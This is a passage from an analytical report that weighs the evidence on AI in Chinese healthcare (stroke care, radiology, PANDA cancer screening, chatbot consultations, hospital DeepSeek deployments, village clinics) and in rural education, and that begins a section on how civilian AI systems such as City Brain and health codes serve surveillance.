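Despite these doubts, the trial is much better evidence than anything in the official reports. It has a fair comparison group and a main outcome that the researchers named before publishing any results. State research programmes, the industry ministry and a company, Beijing Ande Yizhi Technology, helped to pay for it. The state therefore deserves some credit for funding a test that could have produced an unfavourable result.

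The hospitals in the trial were already delivering about 90% of the recommended care without AI. One of the McMaster reviewers expected such a system to help most where doctors follow guidelines least. If so, weaker county hospitals would be the natural place for a second trial, though the software would be of little use in hospitals without a scanner and the recommended drugs.

### Whether AI saves doctors' time

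AI could also help where doctors are scarce by letting them work faster. The developers of PreA found that it shortened consultations in their own randomised trial, but a study of radiologists in Beijing had mixed results.

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) covers 185,044 scan reports by 74 radiologists at two large hospitals that introduced software that detects lung nodules. The study used a method called difference-in-differences rather than randomly assigning scans to AI. The comparison group was scans of other body parts, which the same radiologists read without the software.

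At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, the average time to draft a chest report rose from 6.1 to 7.2 minutes in the first year with AI. Reports on other scans rose by 0.2 minutes over the same period, so the researchers attributed the remaining 0.9 minutes to the software. A difference of that size could be due to chance. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, chest reports took 9.2 minutes before AI and about 6.6 minutes in the second year with it, 28 percent less, while the time for other scans hardly changed.

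Changgung adopted the software later and had no second-year data, so its radiologists may just have needed more time to get used to it. But Anzhen's radiologists also started out much slower, and after two years with AI they were still a little slower than Changgung's had been without it. The software may help slower departments most. The study measured only time, so the faster reports could have been better or worse for patients.

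### Finding pancreatic cancer in Ningbo

Alibaba's AI model PANDA looks for pancreatic cancer in non-contrast CT scans, which are cheap and common in Chinese health check-ups but show the pancreas poorly. About 90 percent of patients with this cancer die within five years, largely because doctors find it late. To train PANDA, a radiologist marked the tumours on clearer scans of more than 2,000 patients, and engineers mapped the marks onto the same patients' non-contrast scans.

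*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, reports that in early tests PANDA beat the average radiologist at identifying the most common form of pancreatic cancer. Researchers also ran it on the past scans of 20,530 consecutive patients. Its specificity was 99.9 percent, meaning it wrongly flagged about one in every 1,000 people who had nothing for it to find.

The Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, in eastern China, began using PANDA in a clinical trial in November 2024. The New York Times reporter Vivian Wang, in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, gives the hospital's figures:

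- PANDA analysed more than 180,000 scans and issued about 1,400 alerts, or one for every 130 scans.
- Doctors decided that about 300 of the alerts needed follow-up.
- About two dozen patients had pancreatic cancer. That is one in 58 of the alerts and one in 12 or 13 of the follow-ups.
- Fourteen of the cancers were at an early stage, or one for every 13,000 scans.

About 98 percent of PANDA's alerts did not lead to a pancreatic cancer diagnosis, partly because the disease is rare. If 30 of the 180,000 people had it, a tool that caught all 30 and wrongly flagged only one healthy person in 1,000 would still give 180 false alarms, or six for every cancer.

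But the hospital had nearly 1,400 alerts without a cancer, more than seven times as many as a rate of one in 1,000 would produce. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the hospital may use a more sensitive setting and also runs PANDA on chest scans. Some of these alerts also point to other illnesses, such as pancreatitis. Still, a hospital that planned its staffing around the published specificity would have had far too few people.

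The roughly 1,100 alerts that doctors dismissed on review took up specialists' time but probably didn't alarm any patients, so the other 300 or so matter more. Ajit Goenka, a Mayo Clinic radiologist, told Wang that hundreds of people may have "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" and had expensive, invasive tests, only to find they were healthy. Zhu Kelei, who heads the hospital's pancreatic department, said it did not have enough staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up. Fewer people than Goenka suggested may therefore have had a needless scare, and some cancers that PANDA flagged may still be undiagnosed. There is also no count of the cancers it missed.

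AI may have saved some patients' lives, but the figures cannot establish Zhu's claim that "you can 100% say AI saved their lives". The 20 patients with the most common type of tumour had come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea, so doctors might have found some of the tumours soon anyway. Several of the scans had raised no concern until PANDA flagged them, and it is most likely to have made a difference in those cases.

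Early detection can also look more useful than it is. Without AI, a patient might be diagnosed when symptoms appear at 60 and die at 61. If AI finds the tumour at 58 and the patient still dies at 61, survival after diagnosis rises from one year to three, but the patient has not lived any longer. This is called lead-time bias. Scans are also more likely to catch slow-growing tumours, because these remain visible without causing symptoms for longer. Qiu Sijun, the retired bricklayer Wang describes, had a rarer and less aggressive tumour than most.

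To find out whether PANDA saves lives, researchers would have to compare deaths from pancreatic cancer among everyone scanned at hospitals with PANDA and at similar hospitals without it. The October 2026 review found no imaging study in which AI led to earlier diagnosis, more operations or longer survival. Wang reports that several clinical trials of PANDA are under way in China. The US Food and Drug Administration has given PANDA "breakthrough device" status, which speeds up the agency's review but doesn't mean it has found that patients benefit.

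Experts do not recommend screening the general population for pancreatic cancer, according to *Factors Associated with Stage at Diagnosis in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from April 2026. The usual case against screening is weaker for PANDA at the Ningbo hospital, which runs it on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Nobody pays for an extra scan or receives extra radiation, so the harm comes only from what follows an alert. Diane Simeone, an American pancreatic surgeon, thought that well-trained radiologists should have spotted some of the tumours in PANDA's published tests without help, but that it could be a useful backstop where specialists are scarce. A clinic in rural Yunnan is also testing it.

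### A chatbot in the doctor's chair

The stroke system and PANDA both advise doctors, but Si, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, tested what happens when patients consult a chatbot directly. They used standardised patients, healthy people who learn a script and present the same symptoms every time, so the researchers know the right diagnosis in advance. Two standardised patients consulted Baidu's ERNIE Bot about either unstable angina (a dangerous kind of chest pain) or asthma. The scripts combined six personal details, such as age and income, in 64 ways. The researchers ran each version three times for each disease, for a total of 384 consultations.

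ERNIE Bot gave the correct diagnosis in 77.3 percent of the consultations and a suitable drug in 94.3 percent. It also asked for unnecessary tests in 91.9 percent and recommended inappropriate or harmful drugs in 57.8 percent.

These figures come from the free version, ERNIE Bot 3.5, between December 2023 and April 2024. In February 2025 Si and colleagues repeated the exercise on a smaller scale with two newer models and with primary-care providers in the Chinese city of Luohe:

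| Who gave the consultation | Consultations | Correct diagnosis | Suitable drug | Unnecessary tests | Inappropriate drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 | 384 | 77.3% | 94.3% | 91.9% | 57.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 40 | 92.5% | 100% | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Providers in Luohe | 40 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

If the samples are comparable, ERNIE Bot would correctly diagnose about 52 more patients in every 100 than the providers in Luohe did. About 57 more would have a needless test, and 38 more would be told to take a drug they should not take. Whether that is an improvement depends on the illness. Missing unstable angina can be fatal, so many people would accept a few needless tests to avoid it, but a patient with only a cold who pays for the tests would be worse off.

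The chatbots offered more diagnoses, tests and drugs than the human providers, which made it easier to be right at least once. ERNIE Bot recommended about four drugs per consultation and DeepSeek nearly six, while the human providers averaged 0.65. When Si and colleagues counted only ERNIE Bot's first diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 55.5 percent, still about twice the rate in Luohe. They also found that the share of tests and drugs that were unnecessary was similar for chatbots and humans, so the providers did less harm with drugs partly because they seldom prescribed any.

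ERNIE Bot covered only 14.5 percent of the standard checklist of questions and examinations. For asthma, it covered about 5 percent of the essential items but diagnosed it correctly 78 percent of the time. It may be good at recognising a textbook case from a few clues. Real patients often digress, leave things out or have several illnesses at once, so its accuracy could be lower in practice.

The findings on equity are mixed. ERNIE Bot recommended an average of 4.45 drugs to patients who said they were well off and 3.73 to poor patients, and it ordered more tests for the well-off group. Patients with rural addresses or rural household registration, which limits access to services in China, got the same quality of advice as urban patients.

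UNSW, the Australian university where several of the researchers work, announced that ERNIE Bot had outperformed "human primary care providers in China", but the comparison rests on only 40 consultations in one city, so the providers' true accuracy could be anywhere from 11 to 39 percent. A doctor working with a chatbot might also do better than either alone, by accepting its diagnosis and removing half of the drugs it recommends. The study did not test this combination, which village clinics are supposed to use.

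All three chatbots in the study are now old, and DeepSeek has since released its V4 models, so 77.3 percent is not a fair estimate of what Chinese chatbots can do today. The models' age is less likely to explain the rate of unnecessary tests, because that rate was no lower in the more accurate models. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a newer study from September 2026, includes DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. But it uses 60 written questions in English about nerve pain from diabetes, with one answer to each. That format can't test whether a chatbot asks the right questions before diagnosing someone or whether it orders unnecessary tests.

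### DeepSeek in the leading hospitals

Some of China's top 100 hospitals began installing DeepSeek's models within weeks of the R1 release, without waiting for studies like these. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted the deployments announced on the hospitals' websites and official accounts on the messaging service WeChat. The first announcement came on 10 February 2025, and there were 37 within a month. By late June, the count had reached 58 deployments in 48 hospitals.

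Hospitals intended 60 percent of these systems to help with diagnosis and 40 percent to recommend treatment.

Only 21 of the 58 announcements (36 percent) clearly stated that the hospital had assessed the system before using it, and 13 (22 percent) gave results. None described how the hospital did the assessment, which cases it used or how it calculated the score. Five mentioned risks and what the hospital was doing about them.

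The hospitals that published results reported accuracy of 90 to 100 percent for diagnosis and 85 to 95 percent for recommending treatment. Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with 27 research papers on DeepSeek in medicine. In the papers that checked its diagnoses against a known right answer, accuracy ranged from 62 to 89 percent. For treatment, the range was 64 to 87 percent.

The hospitals' higher scores might be legitimate. A model adapted to a hospital's own records and tested on its routine cases should do better than a general model tested on difficult cases from outside. But the hospitals published nothing that would show whether the higher scores came from good adaptation or easy tests.

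The research papers also provide fairly weak evidence. Half of them used 21 cases or fewer. A model that gets 19 of 21 cases right scores 90 percent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 99 percent. Most of the papers used simulated cases, and none examined a system installed at any of the 48 hospitals. Three-quarters were published after May 2025, by which time most of the hospitals had already installed their systems.

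Jiang and colleagues concede that hospitals may have done careful tests and kept them private. The 64 percent of announcements that mention no assessment are therefore evidence of poor disclosure, but only weak evidence that hospitals did no testing. The review stops in June 2025, and hospitals may have published more since.

The researchers blame competition between hospitals, which did not want to appear outdated, and rules that are stricter for developers of AI models than for the hospitals that use them. Both explanations seem plausible. Leading hospitals have enough specialists and patients to run a proper trial, as GOLDEN BRIDGE II showed, so it is disappointing that so few reported even a simple test.

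### Village clinics

In China, AI has the most room to improve care in villages. *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that sent standardised patients to five kinds of primary-care provider. Village clinics did much worse than urban community health centres. If the local doctor is often wrong, even a mediocre AI system could help, and this is the best argument for putting AI in villages before the evidence is complete.

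The usage counts from Yunnan and Midu suggest that rural doctors do open these tools, but there is little good evidence on what happens to their patients. Mu and colleagues warn that clinics in many countries have received AI systems that their staff hardly use, and the strongest primary-care trial they cite took place in Kenya. For their own study, they will interview doctors, patients and suppliers in the farming and herding areas of northern China to learn why staff use or ignore the tools, but they will not measure whether patients recover.

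The most relevant published results for village clinics come from Anhui province, where a county introduced an AI system in March 2023 to check prescriptions at 297 village clinics and 21 township health centres. The system warns doctors about "irrational" prescriptions, such as unsuitable antibiotics, and grades each one as low, moderate or high risk. Wu, Qiu and colleagues followed it for four months in *A Health Economic Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence-assisted Prescription Review System*. The share of prescriptions with a problem fell from 27.7 percent in March to 24.1 percent in June.

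That fall is weak evidence because the study has no comparison group. Doctors are most tempted to prescribe needless antibiotics during the cough and cold season, which ends in March, so prescribing might have improved by June without any software. March was also the system's first month of operation, so there are no figures from before it was introduced. And because the software flags the problems, doctors could lower the rate by learning which prescriptions it flags, whether or not the flags are correct.

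The doctors' responses to warnings are more convincing. Doctors changed about 90 percent of the prescriptions the system graded as high risk, but fewer than 30 percent of the others. They were evidently reading the warnings and deciding which mattered. If the system was usually right about the high-risk prescriptions, it probably protected some patients from dangerous mistakes, although Wu and colleagues did not follow patients to check.

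The researchers also calculated that the system paid for itself. Each check cost 2.40 yuan, and in every month the savings on drugs exceeded the cost of the checks. The paper gives the net saving over four months as 125,929 yuan, but that is the monthly average. The monthly figures add up to about 504,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), more than 60 percent of it from March. The calculation leaves out installation costs, so a county that wanted to copy the project would need to budget for those too. The science ministry funded the study through its programme for new-generation AI, and some of the researchers work at a national health research centre.

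Better studies in villages are feasible. *Effectiveness of a primary care-based integrated mobile health intervention for stroke management* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2021) reported a cluster-randomised trial of a mobile health programme for stroke patients in rural China five years before the current push to put AI in clinics.

A trial now under way in Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, could provide much of the missing evidence. Lin and Yuan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*, registered it on 2 August 2026. It covers all 140 villages in one mountainous county, with about 210 village doctors, and tests Ant AFu, a health assistant app from the private company Ant Group. Within each township, a computer randomly assigned the villages to four groups of 35:

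- In the first group, village doctors get training and supported access to the app.
- In the second, doctors get the same, and the researchers also encourage villagers to use the app themselves.
- In the third and fourth, doctors carry on as before and get the training after the study.

Comparing the first group with the last two will show how the app and training affect doctors' work. Comparing the second group with the first will show whether also involving the villagers helps. Every village in the county takes part, so officials can't pick the most promising ones, although the county itself was selected.

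The trial has three main sets of outcomes. The researchers will count how many patients each doctor sees. They will score the quality of diagnosis and prescribing from case records, written test cases and unannounced visits by standardised patients. They will also telephone about 1,400 patients to ask whether they recovered, took their medicine or had to go to hospital. Secondary outcomes include costs, missed danger signs and overuse of antibiotics and steroids. The overuse measure would show whether doctors who use a chatbot overprescribe, as Si and colleagues found chatbots do. Lin and Yuan also plan to withdraw the app from some doctors temporarily to see whether they have learned from it or come to depend on it.

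Publishing in advance which outcomes will be measured makes it harder to report only the flattering ones, a great advantage over a model case. Some choices were still open at registration, including which illnesses to track and how to weight the quality score. The doctors will know which group they are in, and some in the comparison villages may obtain the app themselves. Doctors in the first two groups will also get refresher sessions, telephone support and reminders if they seldom use the app, so a county that only tells its doctors to download it should expect less benefit.

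The registration gives the intervention's length as about six months in one place and its end date as 30 September 2027 in another, so the schedule may have changed. The whole trial is due to end on 30 September 2028. If China keeps to its timetable for general use of AI in primary care by 2030, most village clinics may well have such a system before the results can influence the decision whether to adopt one.

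## What studies of educational technology and AI in Chinese schools found

Like village clinics, rural schools in China struggle to attract well-qualified staff, who tend to prefer cities. The government hopes AI can partly make up for this shortage. The largest trial so far of AI-personalised software in rural classrooms found no benefit, while an older state programme that used recorded lessons and no AI seems to have helped students a lot.

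### What the government wants from AI in schools

According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*, the Ministry of Education's 2025 white paper on AI lists four main uses for the technology, including improving rural schools and reducing teachers' workload. ChinaTalk adds that Japan, unlike China, promised every student a device before introducing AI teaching tools.

The "AI + Education" plan of April 2026, which the ministry issued with four other government bodies, turns these aims into orders. In CSET's translation, officials are to promote AI in rural schools and in the central and western regions, so that pupils can study independently, learn standard Chinese and get a more "balanced" education. The plan also calls for:

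- **For pupils:** AI learning companions, digital records that help to choose what each pupil studies next, and large models for "ideological and political education".
- **For teachers:** help with preparing lessons, marking and answering questions, and AI analysis of classroom teaching, which comes close to the cameras and headbands that some schools have used to monitor pupils.
- **For administrators:** an "intelligent education brain" for planning, and AI that sets, supervises and marks exams.
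- **For the whole system:** a national computing platform for education, large models developed under state organisation for each stage of schooling, and a national base for testing applications.

By 2030 the ministry wants "deep integration" between AI and education, and global influence that ranks among the best. It sets no target for what pupils should learn or how far the gap between rural and urban schools should narrow, but it orders "AI social experiments" and a scientific assessment of how technology affects education. Officials must also promptly publicise outstanding practice, so the published collections of school cases are selected for success, as other model cases are.

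*China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in The Star, describes an AI agent at a Beijing secondary school that analyses weeks of homework, quiz results and class participation before a maths lesson. The agent then produces question sequences for pupils at different levels, which teachers check before using. Matching questions to the pupil is a reasonable idea, and researchers have tested an earlier version of it in the countryside.

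### A trial in 315 rural classes

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI to the Test*, randomly assigned 8,647 pupils in 315 rural primary school classes to three groups:

- The first used practice software in which AI tailored the material to each pupil.
- The second used practice software without the personalisation.
- The third did other educational activities without the software.

According to the trial's public registration, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2021), the researchers drew 105 schools at random from one region of China and took one class from each of grades four, five and six. They sorted the classes into sets of six with similar maths scores, and a computer then assigned the classes in each set to groups. Each group had 105 classes and about 2,800 pupils. The main outcome was pupils' maths scores at the end of the trial.

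The software was in use for about ten weeks, from 4 April to 14 June 2021. The registration does not include the product's name or the hours of use per week, and it contains no mention of a government programme. The project was led from Stanford University, so the result concerns a type of software and is little evidence for or against state direction.

Pupils with the AI software did not score significantly higher. Ma and colleagues report estimates precise enough to rule out more than a trivial benefit, whereas the stroke trial may have been too small to detect a real effect on disability.

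The result was the same for easy and hard test questions, and for pupils who started out weak, average or strong. Average pupils may even have learned less with the AI version than with the plain one, but that finding is tentative. With three groups of pupils to compare, chance would produce at least one statistically significant difference about 14 percent of the time.

The three groups matter because a school that buys AI software gets several things at once. Call the average score P with personalised software, S with plain software and N with no software. Then

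P − N = (S − N) + (P − S)

The total effect of AI practice software is the effect of having practice software at all plus whatever the AI adds. A trial that compared only pupils using AI software with pupils using none would measure that total, and a supplier could credit all of it to AI. *When adaptive learning is effective learning* (Wang, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), for example, compared a Chinese adaptive system with teacher-led instruction. That comparison is useful to a school choosing between the two, but it cannot isolate the effect of personalisation. By then, one such product already had almost two million users in China.

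Personalisation may work better where pupils in the same class differ more in attainment. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* describes classrooms in Rajasthan where the average eighth-grader was at about fourth-grade level in maths and some were at second-grade level, so a grade-eight lesson would be too hard for most of them. In another trial in Rajasthan, de Barros and Ganimian (2023) gave 1,528 pupils the same adaptive software, but only some of them could receive exercises below or above their own grade. After nine months the average effect was zero, as in China, but the weakest pupils gained 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.2 would move an average pupil past about eight classmates in a class of 100.) The weakest third in the Chinese trial had no such gain, perhaps because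 they were not as far behind or because ten weeks was too short.

The registration is dated 28 June 2021, two weeks after the lessons ended, so it protects less against selective reporting than one filed in advance. This is a small concern because researchers looking for a flattering outcome would be unlikely to have chosen this one. A bigger limitation is that the trial predates ChatGPT, and its software had little in common with a chatbot that can discuss a pupil's mistake.

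### Extra practice with and without a computer

The null result is surprising at first because much earlier research found that educational software works in China. SCCEI lists a systematic review whose title refers to "generalizable evidence" that computer-assisted learning improves student learning there.

*Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2024) explains that software programmes often come with more study time and an adult who keeps the children working, either of which could raise scores without a computer. To separate these effects from that of the technology, the researchers ran a trial with 352 classes in 130 rural schools. Some classes got extra practice on computers, some got extra practice by traditional means, and some got no extra practice.

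The software programme as a whole had some positive effects. But Ma and colleagues found that the technology itself generally added little or nothing compared with traditional practice, so a school could apparently have got most of the benefit from workbooks and a supervised hour.

This also helps explain the result of the later AI trial. The third group in that trial spent its time on other educational activities, so the pupils who used the software probably didn't get much more study time. Without extra study time, the software may not add much.

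Computers could still be worth buying if they cost less than printing and marking workbooks, or if children will practise on a screen but not on paper. Neither trial rules out either possibility. For a poor county, though, an hour of supervised practice looks like a better first purchase than a personalisation algorithm.

### Lectures by satellite

The strongest evidence that the Chinese state has used technology to help rural pupils comes from a programme that began in 2004 and involved no AI. The Ministry of Education recorded lessons by some of the country's best teachers and sent the recordings to rural schools by satellite and on disc. Bianchi, Lu and Song (2022), in *The effect of computer-assisted learning on students' long-term development*, found gains in education, work and computer use up to ten years later. Most of the details below come from their December 2020 working paper,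 Bianchi, Lu and Song (2020).

In 2000, 14.3 percent of teachers in rural secondary schools had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 32 percent in the cities. Subsidies had failed to persuade enough good teachers to move to rural areas. The ministry therefore chose teachers with a degree, a senior title and usually more than ten years' experience. It had them record lessons for rural pupils, teaching slowly and repeating the difficult parts. Local teachers stayed in the room to keep order and fix the equipment.

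Between 2004 and 2007 the programme supplied about 440,000 DVD sets, 265,000 satellite receivers and 41,000 computer classrooms. It reached more than 100 million pupils and cost 11.1 billion yuan, or at most 111 yuan (about $17) per pupil. Inspectors visited every year, and more than 800,000 rural teachers took part in training. The researchers roughly estimated that the average middle school pupil had at least six or seven lessons a week with the new equipment.

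The state gave priority to poorer, more rural counties in central and western China, whereas ministries usually try out policies in rich places. About 2,445 counties got the programme and 416, mostly on the coast, did not.

Because installation took several years, Bianchi and colleagues could compare children of the same age in different counties. Jinzhai county got the lectures in 2004, when children born in 1990 were 14 and still in middle school. Taihu county got them in 2006, when children born in 1990 had already left. Those born in 1988 missed the lectures in both places. For any result, such as years of schooling, the effect is then

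(Jinzhai 1990 − Jinzhai 1988) − (Taihu 1990 − Taihu 1988)

The first bracket removes any permanent differences between Jinzhai and other places, and the second removes any changes that happened everywhere between the two birth years. The researchers applied this form of difference-in-differences to 2014 national survey data on 4,996 people who had lived in rural areas at age 12.

Pupils who had the lectures in middle school completed 0.85 more years of education, where the average was about nine. They scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.23 higher in Chinese, and were more likely to use the internet. Those in the labour force earned 59 percent more and did work that relied more on thinking and less on manual skill. The researchers estimate that the programme closed about a fifth of the gap in schooling between rural and urban areas.

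The schooling result holds up fairly well. People who were 15 when the lectures arrived, and so just missed them, had 0.31 more years of education than the oldest people in the sample, a difference that could be chance. Those who were 14 had 1.20 more years. A gradual improvement in rural life would not produce such a jump at a different birth year in each county. Without the richer counties that never got the programme, the estimated gain was still 0.75 years.

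The earnings figure is harder to believe. The researchers calculate that the extra schooling explains only about a third of it. The estimated lifetime gain of about 43,000 yuan per pupil is also a projection, because the people who had the lectures were only aged about 20 to 24 in 2014, and earnings at that age are a poor guide to a whole career.

One year of lectures also seemed to help about as much as three. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the lectures taught pupils how to study, which they needed to learn only once. That is possible, but when more lectures bring little extra benefit, it can also be a sign that another change at the same time caused the improvement. The researchers did account for several other reforms, including new boarding schools and lower school fees.

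The programme may have harmed mental health. In the 2020 paper, people who had the lectures were somewhat more likely to feel anxious and nervous, by 0.17 and 0.24 standard deviations, but both results only just pass a lenient test of significance. There was no clear change in happiness or life satisfaction. The journal's abstract for the 2022 article does not mention mental health, but Northwestern University's business school lists the same article as *The Effects of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development*, with an abstract that reports a decrease in mental health. The harm is not established, but these findings are reason not to cite the programme as harmless.

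The state can claim most of the credit for this success, unlike that of DeepSeek's R1, because it designed the programme, chose the teachers, paid for the equipment and checked that schools used it.

### Access to teaching and personalised practice

The satellite programme gave pupils a teacher who knew the subject well and could explain it, which their schools lacked. The software in the 2026 trial gave pupils a better-chosen sequence of exercises. If a rural school's main problem is that nobody explains fractions clearly, better-chosen exercises may not help much.

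The programme provided computer rooms and internet access along with the lectures, so the equipment might have produced the benefits. In a summary for the website VoxChina, Bianchi, Lu and Song (2021) argue that the teaching was mainly responsible. The lectures were the same everywhere while other parts of the programme varied, and the benefits did not differ much between counties. This evidence is indirect, since no county was assigned the equipment without the lectures.

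The two studies are hard to compare fairly. One followed middle school pupils into adulthood, while the other tested primary pupils after ten weeks. The satellite programme also had more room to improve schooling, because a rural school in 2004 had few qualified teachers and almost no internet. Conditions were better by 2021, so a government that repeated the programme today should expect less from it. The randomised trial's result is less encouraging, but it is the more reliable study.

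The comparison shows that "educational technology" is too broad a category to argue about. Human teachers gave the satellite lectures, so the lectures' success does not support officials who cite it as proof that AI will narrow the gap. It does show that technology can help rural children, which critics overlook when they cite the 2026 trial as proof that it cannot.

### Whether chatbots will do better

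Defenders of the AI plan can reply that all of this evidence concerns older technology. 2021-era adaptive software mostly chooses the next question. A language model can also explain the answer in different ways and respond to the pupil's questions. That makes it more like a teacher, and so closer to what seems to have worked.

An experiment gives this argument some support. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found signs that adding a chatbot tutor to ordinary maths practice software can help pupils. The results were most encouraging when the tutor was part of a system that required pupils to master a type of problem by getting three answers right in a row. Even then, the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

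Chinese pupils, however, mostly use chatbots without any such system. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The pupils were not part of a state programme and chose their own tools, most often Doubao and DeepSeek. The share who had used one rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80 percent by June 2025. Using homework and exam records from the local education bureau, the researchers compared score changes among pupils who had started using AI with those among pupils who never did.

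After students had used AI for six months, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and their average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Scores eventually fell by 24 percent in the high school entrance exam and 18 percent in the university entrance exam. About four in five AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they were probably having the chatbot do it. Exam scores fell only slightly among users who spent as long on homework as everyone else.

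These losses are extremely large. If 80 percent of pupils each lost 20 percent, the county's average exam score would be 16 percent lower than without AI, a drop that teachers would almost certainly notice. Pupils may start using chatbots when they are already losing interest in school, in which case their scores would have fallen anyway and the comparison would overstate the effect of AI. They may also have misremembered when they first used it, although teachers told them to check the registration date in the app. Strömberg and colleagues found that the estimated loss shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by mid-2025, which suggests that pupils or teachers were adapting. The size of the effect is doubtful, but copying answers from a chatbot probably does some harm.

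Good results from a supervised trial may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a pupil uses the same chatbot at home. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* makes this point about the Bank's own work, noting that while development agencies carefully design and evaluate AI tools, generative AI has been spreading without them.

The trial that comes closest to testing the defenders' reply took place in eight rural middle schools in spring 2026. Chen and colleagues at Fudan University registered it (*Learning with Machines*, 2026). It included 880 ninth-graders preparing for the high school entrance exam. A computer assigned 410 of them to use Doubao on a tablet for two hours a day, during the evening period when pupils normally study alone. Each session had a short test, feedback, adaptive practice, a summary and a second test, and pupils earned tokens towards a small gift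 for finishing. The other 470 studied on their own as usual, with a teacher in the room to answer questions.

The main outcome is the entrance exam, which decides whether and where a pupil goes to high school. The researchers will also ask about stress and low mood, a sensible precaution after the satellite study. They expect to be able to detect a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations, but could easily miss a smaller one. Because schools joined between mid-April and mid-May and the sessions ended by 22 June, some pupils had only about half as much tutoring as others.

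This trial has a weakness that Ma and colleagues designed theirs to avoid. The Doubao group also gets a fixed routine, gifts and supervision by research staff, so if its scores rise, two hours of well-organised practice on paper might have raised them as much. The researchers hope to check whether pupils improved most on the topics covered with the chatbot, but practice on paper would produce that pattern too. Pupils in the comparison group are free to use chatbots on their own, which could help or harm them. The study is registered to end on 31 October 2026, and the registry lists no results yet.

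A trial in Shaanxi province tests whether families can learn to use AI well at home. Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Perform*, planned it for about 72 third- and fourth-grade classes in 12 schools across three counties. Pupils in 18 classes get training in using AI for homework, and parents get it in another 18. Another 18 classes in the same schools get no training, and the last 18 are in schools where nobody is trained. Comparing the two untrained groups should show whether the training spreads from class to class, but this comparison is fragile because it depends on only three schools. The outcomes are test scores in Chinese, maths and English after about six months. The training was due to end on 1 July 2026, and this trial has no posted results either.

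*AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance and Child Development* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about parenting, but its design is better for isolating the effect of AI. It assigns 78 primary school classes in a rural county to three groups, in which parents receive a chatbot that gives parenting advice, a printed guidebook adapted from UNICEF guidelines, or nothing. The guidebook is the non-AI comparison, as plain software was in the 2026 trial. If parents with the guidebook do as well as parents with the chatbot, any benefit comes from the advice rather than the AI.

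All three trials use tools or training that researchers chose, and none is designed to test the education models and national platforms that the April plan would bring to rural schools. As with the AI Plus pilots, a lottery to decide which counties get them first would allow a fair test.

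## How civilian AI systems serve surveillance and control

The classroom-analysis tools that China's education ministry wants in schools could help teachers improve their lessons. They could also keep a record of which pupils stop paying attention. Many civilian AI systems have a second use of this kind, and control use can enter a public service in four main ways:

- **Shared data:** a city service passes its data to the police.
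- **Reuse:** officials turn a system built for one purpose to another.
- **Shared suppliers:** a company sells to clinics or schools and also to the police.
- **Built-in monitoring:** the service works by watching the people it serves.

A rule that stopped city services from sending data to the police would not affect cameras in classrooms, so the two need separate safeguards.

### City platforms and the police

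Hangzhou's City Brain is famous for managing traffic, although the evidence that it cut congestion across the city is weak. Other cities have built similar platforms, including one in Shanghai's Pudong district that deals with rubbish, illegal parking and street vendors. ASPI cites a 2019 local news report that Pudong's City Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police. The platform may have started as a police system, since a party newspaper wrote that year that Shanghai had "upgraded" a Public Security Brain into a City Brain. By then 3,400 residential communities had smart security features such as automatic entry gates.

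In part of Pudong, officials hired Baidu to build software that would find illegally parked vehicles and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". ASPI notes that the procurement document does not specify which gatherings should trigger an alarm. An alarm could prevent a crush at a festival or help police break up a protest. The software would count people the same way in both cases, and what happened next would depend on who received the alarm and what orders they had.

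Police do not always use their access to these systems for control. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's police version of City Brain recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers made the arrest within 17 minutes. This was a public benefit if the fugitive was dangerous, but police can use the same system to find a petitioner just as quickly.

### Red health codes in Henan

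During the pandemic, phone apps gave people in China a green, yellow or red health code based on their test results, travel and contacts. A red code could keep someone off trains and out of public buildings. The apps mostly applied fixed rules and needed little AI, but they show how easily officials can reuse an automated system.

In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals. In June, depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their health codes had turned red, although they had no known link to an infection. The party's disciplinary body in Zhengzhou confirmed that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, most of whom had not yet reached the city. It punished five officials.

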